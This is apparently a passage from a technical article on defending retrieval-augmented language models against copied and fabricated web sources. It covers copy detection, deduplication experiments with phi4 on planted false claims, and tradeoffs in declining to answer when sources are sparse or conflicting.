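Researchers looked for ways to detect copying long before language models could search the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared correct facts. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly over ten possible wrong answers. If they work independently, they give the same wrong answer to 0.4% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, this rises to about 16%, which is 40 times as often. Copying makes shared correct answers only 1.2 times as common.

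Detecting copying through shared errors requires sources that overlap on many facts, such as two online product catalogs. Ten pages about one law provide too little evidence. Outdated facts can also produce false positives, because two sites that both failed to update a page share an error without any copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that copying is harder to detect when several sites copy from the same source, or from one another in a chain, than when one site copies directly from another.

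Comparing the text works with fewer pages. Metales and colleagues used MinHash, the technique for finding duplicates in a web index, which matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. They therefore also compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in each pair of articles, and counted the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details were new. This caught 81–91% of the reworded articles, and 74% of those to which a model had added invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, probably because journalists usually add details.

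In a test with invented claims inserted into real news articles, removing copied reports reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted. It accepted 57–67% of them when it was given every report. When it was given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of claims spread by exact copies, 14% of those spread by reworded articles and 34% of those whose rewordings included invented details. Removing the copies also lowered the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points.

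It was much less effective to accept any claim that appeared in two separate groups. If the detector catches each copy with a probability of 0.92, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57.$$

The missed copy then looks like a second source. In a simulation, this rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims. Neither approach detects sites that agree on a false claim and write about it separately.

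Which copy the system keeps also matters. Metales and colleagues kept the earliest report in each group. If a newspaper corrected the effective date in its article on Colorado's law, the old and new versions would be nearly identical, and the system would keep the uncorrected one. For questions whose answers change, it should keep the latest version.

A language model can also look for the origin of a claim by reading the articles, which may credit a news agency or a company's statement. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes instructions for a model to trace each source back to the interview, measurement or dataset behind it, and to pass an answer only if its sources have at least two separate origins. The system should then combine related sources itself, because models don't reliably do so. *Recognizing Study Lineage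 Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to several papers from one clinical trial, even when they recognized the connection.

### When to decline to answer

For obscure subjects, there may be no honest majority. In the experiment with the invented Xiaomi wristband, the nine real pages did not mention the product. In ReliabilityRAG, the model should reply "I don't know" for each of them, and the system would then drop all nine, leaving only the fabricated page and nothing to contradict it.

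A system could decline to answer unless it found two independent sources. This would protect users from a single false page, but it would also reject a lot of accurate information. Metales and colleagues simulated claims in which 80% of the true ones came from a single source. A rule requiring two sources accepted only 22% of the true claims. For example, the legislature's page might have been the only source for the new date just after the governor signed Colorado's new act.

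The system can also decline to answer when the pages conflict. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which studies questions about changing statutes, argues that declining can be safer than giving outdated law. The system could use the model's confidence to help decide when to decline. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) found that models were most confident when evidence from PubMed, Google and Wikipedia agreed and least confident when none of the three agreed. But if the search returns only old articles about Colorado's law, they will all agree, and the model will probably be confident in the wrong date. Copies of the same report can also remove justified doubt. When phi4 was allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of false claims after reading one report, but for only 4% after reading three copies.

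If a model declined to answer whenever pages conflicted, it would leave many questions unanswered. Cattan and colleagues studied a collection of 458 queries, and the pages for 182 of them (40%) disagreed because of opinions, dates or misinformation. When some pages are outdated, they recommend giving the newest information and, if useful, mentioning the older figures. For Colorado, the model could answer that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and explain that articles from before the May 14 signing give June 30. It can do this only if it sees the page that disagrees with the majority. For questions whose answers change, a developer should therefore use the contradiction graph to alert the model to conflicts, not to remove pages.
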